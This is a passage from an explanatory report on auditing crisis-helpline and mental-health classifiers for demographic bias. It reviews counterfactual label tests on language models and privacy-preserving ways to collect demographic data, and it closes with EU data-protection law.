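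The objection to inference is stronger when the results are unreliable, because people then bear the privacy risk for little benefit. A similar dispute arose over the use of BISG in lending cases, where critics questioned whether guesses at borrowers' race could support actions with large legal and financial consequences. Xin and colleagues conclude that such tests should serve as a diagnostic tool, not a definitive measure of discrimination.

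An auditor can reduce the intrusion by keeping only totals. With quantification, the service could estimate how many of the cases the classifier found and missed belong to each group, then delete the individual probabilities. A model still has to process every chat for clues to the writer's identity, so the objection that people never agreed to this remains. But the audit leaves no record labeling a particular texter as gay, Black or transgender.

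Sometimes the auditor doesn't need to know a person's identity. Wang and colleagues point out that dialect may be the most relevant category for auditing a classifier that detects abusive language. A crisis service could likewise compare error rates on messages with and without features of African American Vernacular English. This would measure how the classifier handles the dialect without inferring any texter's race, but it would not reveal a gap affecting Black texters who write in standard English.

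## Testing models by adding demographic labels to the text

An auditor who doesn't know who wrote a text can invent an identity for the writer and check whether the classifier's output depends on it. McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* that this counterfactual test treats a classifier as fair if its output for a person would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. An auditor can't observe the same patient as both a man and a woman, but can run the classifier on the same text twice with a different identity each time.

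### How the test works

The basic version has four steps:

1. Choose a text, such as an anonymous message from someone who can't sleep and sees no point in anything.
2. Make two copies. Add "The writer is a man" to one and "The writer is a woman" to the other, and change nothing else.
3. Run the classifier on both copies.
4. Repeat this with many texts, and count how often the output changes and in which direction.

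Suppose an auditor makes two copies of each of 1,000 messages, one labeling the writer "a woman" and the other "a man". The classifier gives both copies the same answer for 900 messages. It flags 70 messages only with the label "a woman" and 30 only with the label "a man". The output therefore differs for 10% of the messages, and the flag rate is 4 percentage points higher for "a woman".

Some of these outputs might have changed without the label, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently when it is rerun. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites research in which six models changed their decision in 2.5% to 23.7% of reruns with an identical prompt. An auditor should also run identical copies of each prompt to measure this noise. In the example, noise alone could produce a change rate of 10%, but random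 changes should go in both directions about equally often. A split at least as uneven as 70 to 30 would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times, so the label probably had an effect.

The test works on anonymous data because it doesn't require anyone's real group label. The auditor adds each identity in turn to every text, so the groups are equal in size and have the same base rate, and a rare identity is as easy to test as a common one. The auditor can detect a change in output without outcome labels, but needs them to determine which of the two outputs was correct.

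### Sixty identities for each text

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) ran an early large test of this kind in *Unveiling and Mitigating Bias in Mental Health Analysis with Large Language Models*. They inserted identities into the texts because the datasets left out most user information for privacy reasons. They tested ten large language models and four smaller models on eight datasets, most of them collections of Reddit posts. They made 60 versions of each text, varying the writer's gender, race, age, religion, nationality or sexuality, or a combination of these, such as "Buddhist Japanese senior".

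The fairness score measures how much the TPR and FPR vary between identities, with 0% meaning no variation. The table gives the average score across all seven factors for four of the models, prompted without worked examples.

| Model | Depression, patients' emails | Stress, Reddit | Suicide risk, Reddit | Type of disorder, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MentalRoBERTa | 28.0% | 8.0% | 20.4% | 13.4% |
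| Llama3-8B | 9.9% | 46.2% | 29.8% | 28.5% |
| MentaLLaMA-13B | 23.6% | 9.9% | 25.8% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4 | 10.1% | 38.8% | 25.8% | 10.5% |

GPT-4 was much less affected by the labels than MentalRoBERTa when detecting depression in emails, but much more affected when detecting stress on Reddit. A good result on one dataset is therefore weak evidence of how the same model will do on another. It is also hard to tell from the scores how many people the models missed. The paper gives no formula for combining the two rates, and four of its scores are exactly 50%, which suggests the calculation may have reached a limit.

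The models' results varied less by gender and age than by religion and nationality. Part of this difference could come from the method, because the researchers compared two genders directly but used a standard deviation for factors with several categories, such as the 15 nationalities.

A demographic label can affect a model's answer. In one example from the paper, the model classifies a post about money trouble as showing stress, partly because of "the additional stressors of being Black, female, and young".

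### Telling the model to be fair

Wang and colleagues then tested four kinds of fairness prompt on three models and three datasets. They instructed the model to ignore demographics, to consider how its answer might change for another group, to answer as a doctor from a particular group, or to check its assessment for bias and adjust it. The last instruction gave the best fairness score in all nine combinations of model and dataset. It reduced GPT-4's score for stress from 38.2% to 31.6% (lower is fairer), so most of the variation remained.

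The researchers also report that giving models three worked examples with step-by-step reasoning improved fairness, but GPT-4's fairness score improved on four datasets and got worse on the other four. The examples may have contributed to these mixed results, because they use the demographic label as evidence. One includes the reasoning that a "cultural emphasis on harmony" may explain a Buddhist Chinese woman's pleasant relations with a coworker.

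*Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* compared prompts for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on X-ray and scan cases. It found ten significant demographic differences in accuracy with basic prompts and none when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning first.

A crisis service that holds no demographic information can send the classifier only the message, which is a simpler remedy than a fairness prompt. The prompt might still help when texters mention their own identity, but a test with inserted labels doesn't show how well it works on their natural wording.

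### Questions written by clinicians

Reddit posts may contain clues that contradict an inserted label, such as a mention of the writer's pregnancy in a post attributed to a man. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using cases designed for the purpose. Clinicians wrote the 203 multiple-choice questions in its dataset, MENTAT, which cover diagnosis, treatment, triage, monitoring and documentation. The team removed demographic details irrelevant to the decision, so that the same question could describe patients of different genders, ages and ethnicities.

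Averaged across 21 models, accuracy was 10 percentage points higher for male-coded than for female-coded patients in monitoring and documentation, and 8 points higher in triage. In diagnosis it was almost equal, at 84% for male-coded and 85% for female-coded patients.

The monitoring category has only 49 questions, so the gap there amounts to four or five questions per model. Its size may also depend on how the researchers averaged the results. The models' average accuracy in monitoring was 65% in the main test but between 71% and 81% for the three genders, although both tests used the same questions. The researchers gave more weight to models whose accuracy was more precisely estimated, and these weights can differ between genders.

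Accuracy also varied with the wording of the label. In monitoring, it was 78% for patients described as "Black" and 70% for those described as "African American". This difference is as large as the gender gap in triage, even though the two terms largely describe the same people.

Accuracy also doesn't show what kind of mistake the models made. A wrong triage answer could send a woman to hospital unnecessarily or leave her at home when she needs urgent care.

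### Clear and ambiguous eating disorders

McCalla and colleagues wrote 1,152 short case descriptions. Each began with the patient's gender, ethnicity, age group, income level, command of English, and urban or non-urban home. Half then described a clear case of anorexia, while the other half described symptoms that could also indicate another condition, usually depression. Ten models from five families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, had to name a single diagnosis.

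The models almost always diagnosed anorexia in the clear cases, whatever the patient's stated identity. In the ambiguous cases, they diagnosed depression in 24.8% of White patients, 62% of Black patients and 71% of Latine patients. They diagnosed anorexia most often in Asian patients, at 46.4%, compared with 25.4% of White patients.

The percentage of Black patients who received a depression diagnosis was 2.5 times the percentage of White patients who did. The paper describes Black patients as over six times more likely to receive one, but that figure is an odds ratio.

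The higher overall rate of depression diagnoses for Black patients comes entirely from women. The models never diagnosed depression in a White woman in 720 attempts, so they must have diagnosed it in about half of the White men. When the researchers analysed gender and ethnicity together, Black men had lower odds of a depression diagnosis than White men.

Ten models never gave White women this diagnosis, which is surprising because the models agreed only moderately on ambiguous cases. According to the paper, the clinical text was identical within each matched pair. The case descriptions are public, so other researchers can check whether anything besides the stated identity contributed to the pattern.

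If adding a demographic label raises every depression score by 0.05, it will change the decision only for texts that originally scored less than 0.05 below the threshold. An auditor who uses only obvious cases may find no changed decisions, so the test should include borderline texts and compare scores as well as decisions.

### Patients invented from a label

An auditor with too few texts from one group might ask a language model to write more. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (Keough, 2026) tested how realistically language models simulate patients. Four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-3-Flash, answered questionnaires as people described by race, gender identity, income and relationship status. Keough compared 28,800 sets of answers with data from a US health survey.

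The average PHQ-8 score was 2.8 to 5.5 points too high in every group with survey data. The largest error, for people with low incomes, fell to 4.2 points when Keough compared them only with low-income adults on Medicaid, the public health insurance mentioned in their descriptions.

The models also failed to reproduce real differences between groups. In the survey, Black adults scored 0.33 points higher than White adults on average. The invented Black patients scored 0.13 points lower than the invented White patients, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The survey's gap between Hispanic and White adults also disappeared among the invented patients.

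None of the 14,400 invented patients who weren't transgender had a severe score of 20 or more, although about one in 170 American adults does. An audit based on such patients couldn't measure how many severe cases a classifier misses. The study used questionnaire answers rather than written messages, but a model that gets a group's symptoms wrong is unlikely to write realistic messages for that group.

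### GPT-4's replies to Reddit users

*Can AI Relate* (Gabriel, Puri and colleagues, 2024) compared a counterfactual test with results on real posts. It studied the empathy of GPT-4's replies to people seeking mental-health support, rather than the model's ability to detect a condition.

The researchers first asked GPT-4 to guess the ethnicity, age and gender of Reddit users from their posts. On 100 posts, it agreed with a human checker 94% of the time for race, 84% for age and 81% for gender. These figures include cases where both found too little evidence to decide, so they don't mean that GPT-4 identified the race of 94% of writers.

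For the counterfactual test, the researchers took 11 posts that did not reveal the writer's demographics. They added either a direct statement, such as "I am a 32yo Black woman", or a hint, such as a mention of natural hair. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average empathy of GPT-4's replies ranged from 0.47 to 0.55 across the identities and was 0.53 for the original posts. Replies written by people varied more, from 0.34 to 0.54.

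On real posts, the differences were clearer. GPT-4's replies to people it had identified as Black were 2% to 13% less empathetic than its replies to people whose race it couldn't identify, according to the paper's summary (the introduction gives 2% to 15%). Several of these differences were statistically significant. When the researchers instructed GPT-4 to take race, gender and age into account, they found no significant differences. This is weak evidence that the instruction worked, since the sample included only 47 posts by people GPT-4 had identified as White.

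The posts might have differed in topic or severity, so the lower empathy isn't necessarily a reaction to race. GPT-4 guessed the groups itself, so the results can't show how it treats Black users whose posts contain no clues that it recognises. The counterfactual test used 11 posts, which may have been too few to detect a small effect. Even so, real posts can differ in ways that an added sentence doesn't reproduce.

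### How a classifier can pass the test and still miss people

Suppose, as before, that the classifier finds 90% of the depressed people who write about sadness but only 40% of those who write about pain and tiredness. In the running example, this alone can produce the whole gap between the groups:

| | Write about sadness | Write about pain and tiredness | Found on average | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
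| Group A | 144 | 16 | 136 of 160 | 0.85 |
| Group B | 16 | 24 | 24 of 40 | 0.60 |

Suppose a classifier ignores demographic labels completely but misses 40% of the depressed people in group B. The auditor adds "The writer belongs to group A" and then "The writer belongs to group B" to every text. No output changes, so the classifier passes the counterfactual test despite missing those people.

The test can't detect this gap because it changes the label but not the description of the symptoms. A message about pain still describes pain whichever group the auditor assigns to its writer. The test therefore misses real language differences of this kind, such as those in the Facebook study of Black and White Americans.

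A classifier can also fail the test without having a gap in TPR. Suppose the service does record people's groups, and the label "group B" makes the classifier more sensitive to pain and tiredness. It now finds 20 of the 24 people in group B who write about these symptoms and 14 of the 16 who write about sadness. Its TPR in group B is therefore 34/40, or 0.85, the same as in group A. The classifier fails the test because the label changes many outputs, but those changes remove the gap. They may also cause more false alarms in group B.

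Finally, a label may change a classifier's output in a test but never appear in real use. If an anonymous helpline's classifier receives only the message, even a large change in output from adding "The writer is Black" will not affect Black texters who don't mention their race.

### Stated labels, names and dialect

Adding the writer's gender, religion and nationality to the start of a crisis message makes it unlike most real ones. Young and Matthews also point out that developers train models to respond carefully to characteristics such as race, so a stated label may prompt a more guarded answer than an indirect clue would. Many auditors therefore use first names instead. They should use several per group, because with only one they can't separate the effect of the group from that of the name.

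*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of signalling a user's identity in 14.8 million requests for health, salary and legal advice. The four ways were stating race and gender directly, giving the user's first name, adding earlier conversations, and rewriting the question in African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The models were Llama-3.1 8B, OLMo2-7B and GPT-5.2.

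The researchers measured how each signal changed the answers compared with no signal. The changes for Black and White users had an average correlation of 0.98 when the kind of signal was the same, but the correlation between different kinds of signal for the same racial group was only 0.66. How race was signalled therefore affected the answers more than which race was signalled. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, some signals favoured Black users while others favoured White users.

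AAVE differed most from the other signals. Rewriting messages in a dialect could also bring a counterfactual test closer to real differences in language, because it changes the wording of the messages themselves. In this study, GPT-5 nano rewrote the messages and a native speaker checked them. For a mental-health test, a clinician would also need to confirm that each new version expressed the same level of distress. Even a faithful rewrite changes only the dialect, so it won't reveal a gap that arises because two groups tend to mention different symptoms.

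Young and Matthews used both labels and names in their own two studies of pain treatment. They tested 24 configurations of 17 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. None of the 1,386 comparisons between patient identities remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. Pain ratings differed by less than one point on a scale from 0 to 10. The evidence on opioid prescriptions was less precise, and a difference of about 20 percentage points was still possible in the first study.

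The choice of model made a much larger difference. For the same White male patient, the share of responses recommending the higher opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93% across configurations. In the eating-disorder study, one version of Claude diagnosed anorexia in 45.6% of ambiguous cases and another in 12.9%. A service that switches to a newer model should therefore repeat the test with its own prompt and settings. It can do this before launch because the test doesn't require recruiting anyone.

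### When identity is clinically relevant

The counterfactual test treats any change in output as a fault, but a person's identity can carry real information about risk. Suppose 10% of one group and 20% of another are depressed, and that in both groups a certain message is three times as common among depressed people as among others. The probability that a person who writes it is depressed is

3 × 0.10 / (3 × 0.10 + 0.90) = 0.25

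in the first group, and

3 × 0.20 / (3 × 0.20 + 0.80) ≈ 0.43

in the second. A classifier that gives both people the same score passes the counterfactual test, but that score is wrong for at least one of them. Calibration would require different scores.

Hansen and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Gender Associations in LLM-Mediated ADHD Self-Diagnosis*, argue that an even split between genders is the wrong standard when a condition or its symptoms are not equally common in men and women. They asked GPT-4o to associate a sentence describing a symptom of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) with women, men or the unrelated word "basketball", and compared its answers with the gender split in a sample of 2,257 adults with ADHD. With the words "women" and "men", GPT-4o generally chose women too often. When first names replaced those words, its answers ranged from nearly even to close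 to the clinical figures.

But clinical figures can also be biased. Doctors often diagnose ADHD later in girls and women than in boys and men, or miss it, so a model that matches the recorded rates may reproduce those omissions. An auditor therefore has to decide in advance which differences a classifier may use, which requires evidence of how common the condition really is in each group. Inserted labels can't provide this evidence because they contain no information about the people who wrote the texts.

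## Collecting demographic data without identifying respondents

To find out whether a classifier misses more people in one group than another, a service has to ask at least some people which group they belong to. It can do this without learning their names, and in some designs without learning anyone's true answer. The table compares five designs.

| Design | What people provide | Who sees individual answers | What the auditor can estimate | What can go wrong |
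|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad optional questions | Gender, race and age band | The service | The gap among people who answer | Those who answer may be unusual, and rare combinations can identify them |
| Separate audit panel | Demographics, a questionnaire and some writing | The panel's organisers | The gap among volunteers, including small groups | Volunteers may not write like people in a crisis |
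| Trusted third party | A group label, stored under a random code | The third party | The gap among people who answer | Someone may hack or misuse the third party's records |
| Secure computation | A group label, split into meaningless pieces | Nobody, unless the holders of the pieces collude | Totals for each group, and gaps based on them | The system is expensive, and a total for a tiny group can expose its members |
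| Randomised answers | An answer that is deliberately wrong some of the time | Nobody sees the true answer | The gap, but imprecisely | Small groups disappear in the noise |

### How many people an audit needs

Suppose an auditor wants to estimate the gap in true positive rate (TPR) between two groups to within 0.05, and both rates are near 0.8. With n depressed people in each group, the 95% margin of error is

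1.96 × √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / n)

which falls to 0.05 when n is about 490. If a group makes up 10% of users and 10% of its members are depressed, only one user in 100 counts towards its TPR. The auditor therefore needs about 49,000 users with group labels.

That figure applies to two groups of this size. If the auditor compares one such group with all other users, the second TPR is much more precise, and about 27,000 labelled users are enough. Reliably detecting a gap takes more data than estimating it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.05 between two such groups, the auditor needs about 1,000 cases in each, or 100,000 labelled users.

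Many users won't state their demographic group. If one in five does, the service has to ask 245,000 people to get 49,000 labels. At Shout's completion rate of 13.75%, it would have to ask about 356,000.

### Crisis Text Line's survey

*Individuals who text crisis text line* (Pisani, Gould and colleagues, 2022) analysed a year of Crisis Text Line data, starting in October 2017. Of 380,850 texters, 22.5% answered at least the first question of the optional survey after a conversation. The survey asked for an age band instead of an exact age to make respondents harder to identify. About 67,000 people, or 18% of all texters, stated their race.

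The table shows how many respondents in six of the groups were suicidal according to their counsellors. The last column counts people with a plan, the means to carry it out and a time frame of 24 hours.

| Stated race | Respondents | Any suicidal thoughts | Highest risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 37,979 | 8,748 | 514 |
| Black | 5,842 | 1,345 | 98 |
| Asian | 2,462 | 583 | 32 |
| Native American | 753 | 195 | 14 |
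| Middle Eastern or North African | 453 | 82 | 1 |
| Pacific Islander | 276 | 63 | 3 |

If a classifier found about 80% of people with any suicidal thoughts, an auditor with these numbers could estimate the gap in detection rates between Black and White texters to within 2 percentage points, and between Native American and White texters to within 6. For people at the highest risk, the margins would be 9 and 21 points.

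The survey does not go to texters for whom the service called emergency help, which happens in less than 1% of conversations. Finding these people is the most important task of a risk classifier, and a higher response rate would not bring them into the audit. The Israeli helpline Sahar avoids this problem by asking for age and gender before the chat, but this means a person in danger faces questions before reaching a counsellor.

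Pisani and colleagues also reweighted the survey to represent all texters, and the results barely changed. This is somewhat reassuring, but weighting can correct only for differences that the service has recorded.

*Varying Vulnerabilities, Common Strengths* (Crisis Text Line, 2023) used the survey to compare risk between groups in 386,253 conversations with texters under 18. Counsellors recorded suicidal thoughts in over 37% of conversations with trans texters, 29% of those with texters who identified only as boys or men, and 27% of those with texters who identified only as girls or women. These figures don't measure how often a classifier missed suicidal thoughts, but they imply roughly 100,000 conversations with both a group label and a record of suicidal thoughts. If Crisis Text Line linked these conversations to its classifier's scores, it could measure gaps for much smaller groups than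 most published audits can. It would have to allow for counsellors overlooking suicidal thoughts or recording them by mistake.

### Hiding small counts

A common rule is not to publish counts below five. In the table above, this rule would hide the counts of Middle Eastern (one) and Pacific Islander (three) respondents at the highest risk. If those counts were published, someone who knew that a Pacific Islander friend had answered the survey would learn more about that friend's likely risk.

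Hiding one number is often not enough. The full results also show that 371 of the 453 Middle Eastern respondents had no suicidal thoughts and 81 were at lower levels of risk. Anyone can subtract these from 453 to recover the missing 1, so the organisation would have to hide a second number in the same row.

The rule leaves the smallest groups out of an audit. It can also distort the results for slightly larger groups, because it tends to hide good results and leave worse ones visible. Suppose a classifier finds 28 of the 32 Asian texters at the highest risk and misses 4. The auditor has to hide the 4, and also the 28, because a reader could subtract 28 from 32. If the classifier had missed 8 instead, the auditor could have published the result.

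Combining several years of data avoids merging groups but can take too long. With 14 Native American respondents at the highest risk each year, estimating the gap with White texters to within 0.05 would take about 18 years. For respondents with any suicidal thoughts, it would take just over a year.

### Recruiting a separate panel

A service can reach small groups faster by recruiting a panel of volunteers for the audit. The volunteers state their demographics, complete a questionnaire such as the PHQ-9 and provide writing for the classifier to score. Because the service chooses how many people to recruit from each group, it can find 490 depressed members of a group among about 4,900 recruits from that group, instead of needing 49,000 ordinary users. The service's other users don't have to reveal anything.

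Panel members can take time to read a consent form, which someone in a crisis can't easily do. For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2020) interviewed 38 people who work on or around algorithmic fairness, mostly at technology companies. Few had data on users' race, but some of their organisations had collected it for user studies, with informed consent, payment and strict legal review.

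The main weakness of a panel is that its members may not write as real users do. A volunteer describing the past two weeks for a researcher may write more calmly and fully than someone texting a helpline at night, and the difference may be larger in some groups than in others. Participants in the Sona study gave demographic details and completed the PHQ-9, but they also talked to the chatbot itself, which is closer to real use. A panel could do the same, though its members would still know that researchers were studying them.

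### Giving the labels to a third party

Veale and Binns (2017), in *Fairer machine learning in the real world*, propose that a trusted third party hold the sensitive data needed to detect discrimination. For a crisis service, this could work as follows:

1. The service gives each texter a random code and a link to the third party's survey.
2. The third party stores the texter's gender and race under that code, without receiving the conversation.
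3. The service sends the third party the code, the classifier's prediction and the outcome label.
4. The third party calculates the error rates for each group and returns only those.

Small helplines may not be able to afford such an arrangement. According to Privacy International's *Three approaches to mitigating hidden bias in machine learning*, Veale and Binns also suggest online platforms where organisations could share what they know about bias. A helpline could use one to learn which groups other services' classifiers had worked poorly for, though it would still have to test its own classifier.

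Andrus and colleagues warn that the third party also takes over difficult decisions, such as which groups to compare and what to do about a gap between them. If the third party has no power over the product and the service has handed over responsibility, perhaps nobody will act on the results.

Airbnb's Project Lighthouse uses an outside partner to measure whether hosts accept guests of different races equally often. Because discrimination depends on what a host sees, the partner's staff record the race they perceive from a guest's photo and first name. *Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data* (Basu, Berman and colleagues, 2022) explains how the company avoids linking that label to an account.

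Airbnb first removes account numbers from the booking records and groups guests with similar numbers of acceptances and rejections, so that at least k guests share the same figures (k-anonymity). It then encrypts the names and photos so that only the partner can read them. After the partner returns the labels, Airbnb changes one at random in any group where everyone has the same perceived race. Otherwise, anyone who could tell which group a guest was in would know the guest's label. The system deletes the stored data after 30 days.

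In simulations, these steps increased the smallest detectable effect by 0% to 20%, depending on k. With a 20% increase, Airbnb needs about 44% more data to detect the same effect, but it can easily obtain that much. Its 2021 results came from a random sample of 750,000 reservation requests, according to The Spokesman-Review.

Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024) reports that guests perceived as Black succeeded in booking 91.4% of the time in 2021, compared with 94.1% for guests perceived as White. By 2023 the rates had risen to 94.8% and 96.2%, which reduced the gap from 2.7 to 1.4 percentage points. The relative difference in failure rates shrank less, with guests perceived as Black failing to book 1.46 times as often as guests perceived as White in 2021 and 1.37 times as often in 2023. Airbnb credits several factors for the improvement, including a change that made pending requests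 more prominent to hosts, so that fewer went unanswered.

A text-only helpline has no photos to label, but it could likewise separate the people who hold the records from those who hold the group labels.

### Computing totals from secret pieces

If a third party stores demographic labels in readable form, a hacker could steal them. In *Blind Justice*, Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues (2018) raise this objection to Veale and Binns's proposal and suggest splitting each label between the company and a regulator so that neither can read it alone.

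The method is called additive secret sharing. Suppose three depressed people each send a random number to a regulator and a second number to the service. Each person chooses the second number so that their two numbers add up to a number ending in 01 if they belong to group B and in 00 if they belong to group A.

| | Group | Sent to regulator | Sent to service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | B | 57 | 44 |
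| Person 2 | A | 20 | 80 |
| Person 3 | B | 83 | 18 |
| Last two digits of total | | 60 | 42 |

Each number on its own is random, so no one can learn anything about its sender from it. But the totals, 60 and 42, add up to 102, which ends in 02, so two of the three people belong to group B. If the classifier found only persons 1 and 2, the auditor adds up only their numbers. Those totals, 77 and 24, add up to 101, which ends in 01, so the classifier found one of the two people in group B. Its TPR for the group is 0.5. Real systems use the same arithmetic with much larger numbers.

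The protection fails if the regulator and the service combine their numbers for individual people, and Kilbertus and colleagues assume that they won't. It also fails if the service may request any total. A total for one person reveals that person's group, and so does the difference between a total for 100 people and a total for 99 of them. The system therefore needs either a minimum group size and limits on overlapping requests, or noise added to each total.

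Kilbertus and colleagues also use encryption to hide the company's model from the regulator and to let users check that the company is still using the model that passed the audit, which would be useful if a service changes models often. However, their implementation only tests whether groups have similar flag rates, and they leave TPR to future work. In the basic version of the audit, the regulator receives users' other data in readable form, which for a crisis service would mean the messages themselves. Kilbertus and colleagues say that encrypting everything would only double the computation.

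### Meta's and LinkedIn's systems

Meta adopted secret sharing for a voluntary survey that asked Instagram users in the US one question about their race or ethnicity. As Meta's *Assessing fairness of our products while protecting people's privacy* (2022) explains, an outside survey company receives the answers under random codes. Meta knows which account belongs to each code but never receives the answers. The survey company splits the answers into pieces, sends the pieces to several facilitators, including three universities, and deletes the originals within 30 days.

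To test a model, Meta encrypts the model's outputs and sends them to the facilitators, who return a single sum for each group with random noise added. A crisis service could calculate each group's true positive rate (TPR) in this way by requesting one sum for the number of cases in the group and another for the number of those cases the classifier found.

The announcement came at the start of the project and contains no measurements of a gap. Meta later wrote that it had improved its ability to measure differences by race, but it does not appear to have published a result from the survey. The survey is therefore a precedent only for the method. For housing adverts, Meta instead inferred users' race from their surnames and addresses and added noise to the results. The consultancy Guidehouse checked that this system met the targets Meta had agreed with the US government.

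*Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026), a paper from LinkedIn, reports that only about 6% of the company's US members have stated their race, and that these members differ systematically from the rest. The company combines their answers with estimates based on surname and location. One team holds these data and another holds the outputs of the model under test. Encryption lets them calculate averages for each group without either team seeing both kinds of data for any member. Both teams work for LinkedIn, so outsiders still have to trust the company.

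The researchers tested two ranking systems and found low bias in both. In one test, they merged Black, Hispanic and Native American members into a single group because comparing all six racial categories would have required more data. In the other, they kept the categories separate and concluded that bias was low because the groups' confidence intervals overlapped. This criterion is lenient because, for two equally precise estimates, the intervals stop overlapping only when the gap is about 1.4 times the smallest statistically significant one. Surname-based estimates also tend to understate gaps between groups when the estimates are uncertain.

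Cost is another obstacle for a charity. Osoba and colleagues found that testing software split between two parties cost at least ten times as much as testing a comparable single-party system.

### Answers that are deliberately wrong

Randomised response lets people hide their group without an outside partner. Each person is asked whether they belong to group A or B, then tosses a coin in private. On heads, they answer truthfully. On tails, they toss again and answer A for heads or B for tails. The recorded answer is then true with probability 0.75. A phone can do this automatically and send only the result.

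A member of group B is three times as likely to produce the answer "B" as a member of group A. Privacy researchers describe this ratio with a number called epsilon (ε), defined by

e^ε = 0.75 / 0.25 = 3

which gives ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.1. A smaller epsilon means stronger protection. LinkedIn applies the same technique to its members' stated race with an epsilon of 4.5, which allows a ratio of about 90. If 20% of users belong to group B, someone with "B" on record has only a 43% chance of really belonging to it.

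The auditor can correct for the false answers because their rate is known. If p is the true share of group B and r is the recorded share, then

r = 0.75p + 0.25(1 − p), so p = 2r − 0.5

A recorded share of 35% therefore means a true share of 20%.

This correction doubles any chance error in r, so the variance of the estimate is 4r(1 − r)/n, compared with p(1 − p)/n for truthful answers. Since r is at least as close to one half as p is, r(1 − r) is never smaller than p(1 − p). The auditor therefore needs at least four times as many respondents for the same precision, and many more if the group is small.

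| True share of group B | Recorded share | People needed, compared with truthful answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 4 times |
| 20% | 35% | 5.7 times |
| 10% | 30% | 9.3 times |
| 1% | 25.5% | 77 times |

To estimate a TPR gap, the auditor corrects the found and missed cases separately. In the running example, where the classifier finds 24 of the 40 depressed people in group B and 136 of the 160 in group A, the average results would be:

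| | Really in B | Recorded as B | Corrected number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 found cases | 24 | 52 | 2 × 52 − 80 = 24 |
| 40 missed cases | 16 | 18 | 2 × 18 − 20 = 16 |

Coin flips cause the false answers, so errors in the reported groups are unrelated to the classifier's errors. That isn't guaranteed when a model predicts people's groups from their writing. However, the false answers make the estimates less precise. In this audit, the margin of error on the gap of 0.25 would grow from 0.16 to about 0.36, which is too wide to distinguish the gap from zero. Estimating the TPR gap between a group that makes up 10% of users and everyone else to within 0.05 would take about 255,000 labelled users instead of 27,000.

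Juarez and Korolova (2022), in *You Can't Fix What You Can't Measure*, developed a version for models that run on people's phones. It also adds noise to the record of how well the model worked for each person, because the model's performance can be a clue to that person's group. With an epsilon of 1.86, they guarantee an error below 0.1 with 100,000 users and below 0.01 with 10 million. They call these guarantees overly conservative, but the error still grows quickly for groups that make up less than 1% of users.

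A crisis service would face two further problems. First, the guarantee limits only what the answer adds to what is already known. If a model estimates from someone's messages an 80% probability that they belong to group B, a recorded "B" raises it to 92%. Second, repeated answers cancel out the noise. More than a third of the survey respondents in Pisani and colleagues' study had texted more than once in the year. If someone gave a fresh answer ten times, eight "B"s and two "A"s would be 729 times as likely from a member of group B as from a member of group A. To prevent this, the texter's phone would have to store the first random answer and reuse it.

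### Consent and misuse

None of these methods gives people a reason to answer. One person told Andrus and colleagues that their team had asked a social media platform's users whether they would share more demographic information. The consensus was no, because users suspected that the company would use it to decide what to show them. Some practitioners doubted that their employers would use data collected for fairness tests only for those tests.

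Crisis Text Line's arrangement with Loris gives texters a similar reason for doubt. A promise to use demographic answers only for an audit is more credible if the service can't read them, or deletes them on a fixed date. One consultant whom Andrus and colleagues interviewed suggested that outside auditors could insist on enforceable public commitments of this kind. Such commitments don't settle whether the law permits the collection.

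No mental-health service appears to have published a classifier audit that uses secure computation or randomised answers. A paid panel and a few optional questions are more realistic for a small helpline, which could tell people exactly which test their answers are for. Andrus and colleagues recommend that an organisation set a clear goal and give a team the power to act on its findings before collecting demographic data, and that it involve the people whose data it wants.

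The remedy for a disparity may lie outside the model. At one healthcare organisation, a model predicted worse outcomes from sepsis for people who spoke English as a second language. Staff traced part of the problem to a lack of information about sepsis in Spanish. They could identify this cause because the organisation had recorded its patients' languages.

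## What data-protection and discrimination law allows

In the EU, the UK and the US, a mental-health service can usually keep demographic answers for a fairness audit if it meets certain conditions. But most privacy duties no longer apply once nobody can trace the data to a person, and few services have a clear legal duty to look for performance gaps between groups. It is therefore often easier for a service not to collect demographic answers, even where the law permits an audit.

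### Anonymous and sensitive data in the EU

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, meaning any information about an identified or identifiable person. Recital 26, part of its explanatory preamble, excludes anonymous data. To decide whether a person is identifiable, an organisation has to consider every means that someone is reasonably likely to use to identify them, including singling out their record. How likely a means is to be used depends partly on its cost, the time it takes and the technology available.

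If the data pass this test, the organisation no longer needs a legal basis for each use, has no deletion deadline and doesn't have to answer requests from people who want to see their records.

The test doesn't require the organisation to delete group labels unless a combination of them could single someone out, as in the workplace survey. The text can also fail the test. It is harder to argue that a detailed transcript is anonymous now that language models can identify some writers cheaply.

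Replacing names with codes does not make data anonymous for an organisation that can reverse the codes. In September 2025, however, the EU's Court of Justice held that coded data can count as non-personal for a recipient who has no realistic way of identifying anyone. An outside auditor can rely on this ruling only if the chats themselves don't reveal who wrote them.

Article 9 of the GDPR bans the use of special categories of data unless an exception applies. These categories include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not gender or age. An auditor who compares men with women therefore needs no exception for the gender labels, though the service already needs one for the conversations, which reveal people's mental health. Inferring a sensitive label probably doesn't avoid the ban. The Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data that indirectly reveal someone's sexual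 orientation can fall into a special category, and the same reasoning would cover ethnicity inferred from a chat.

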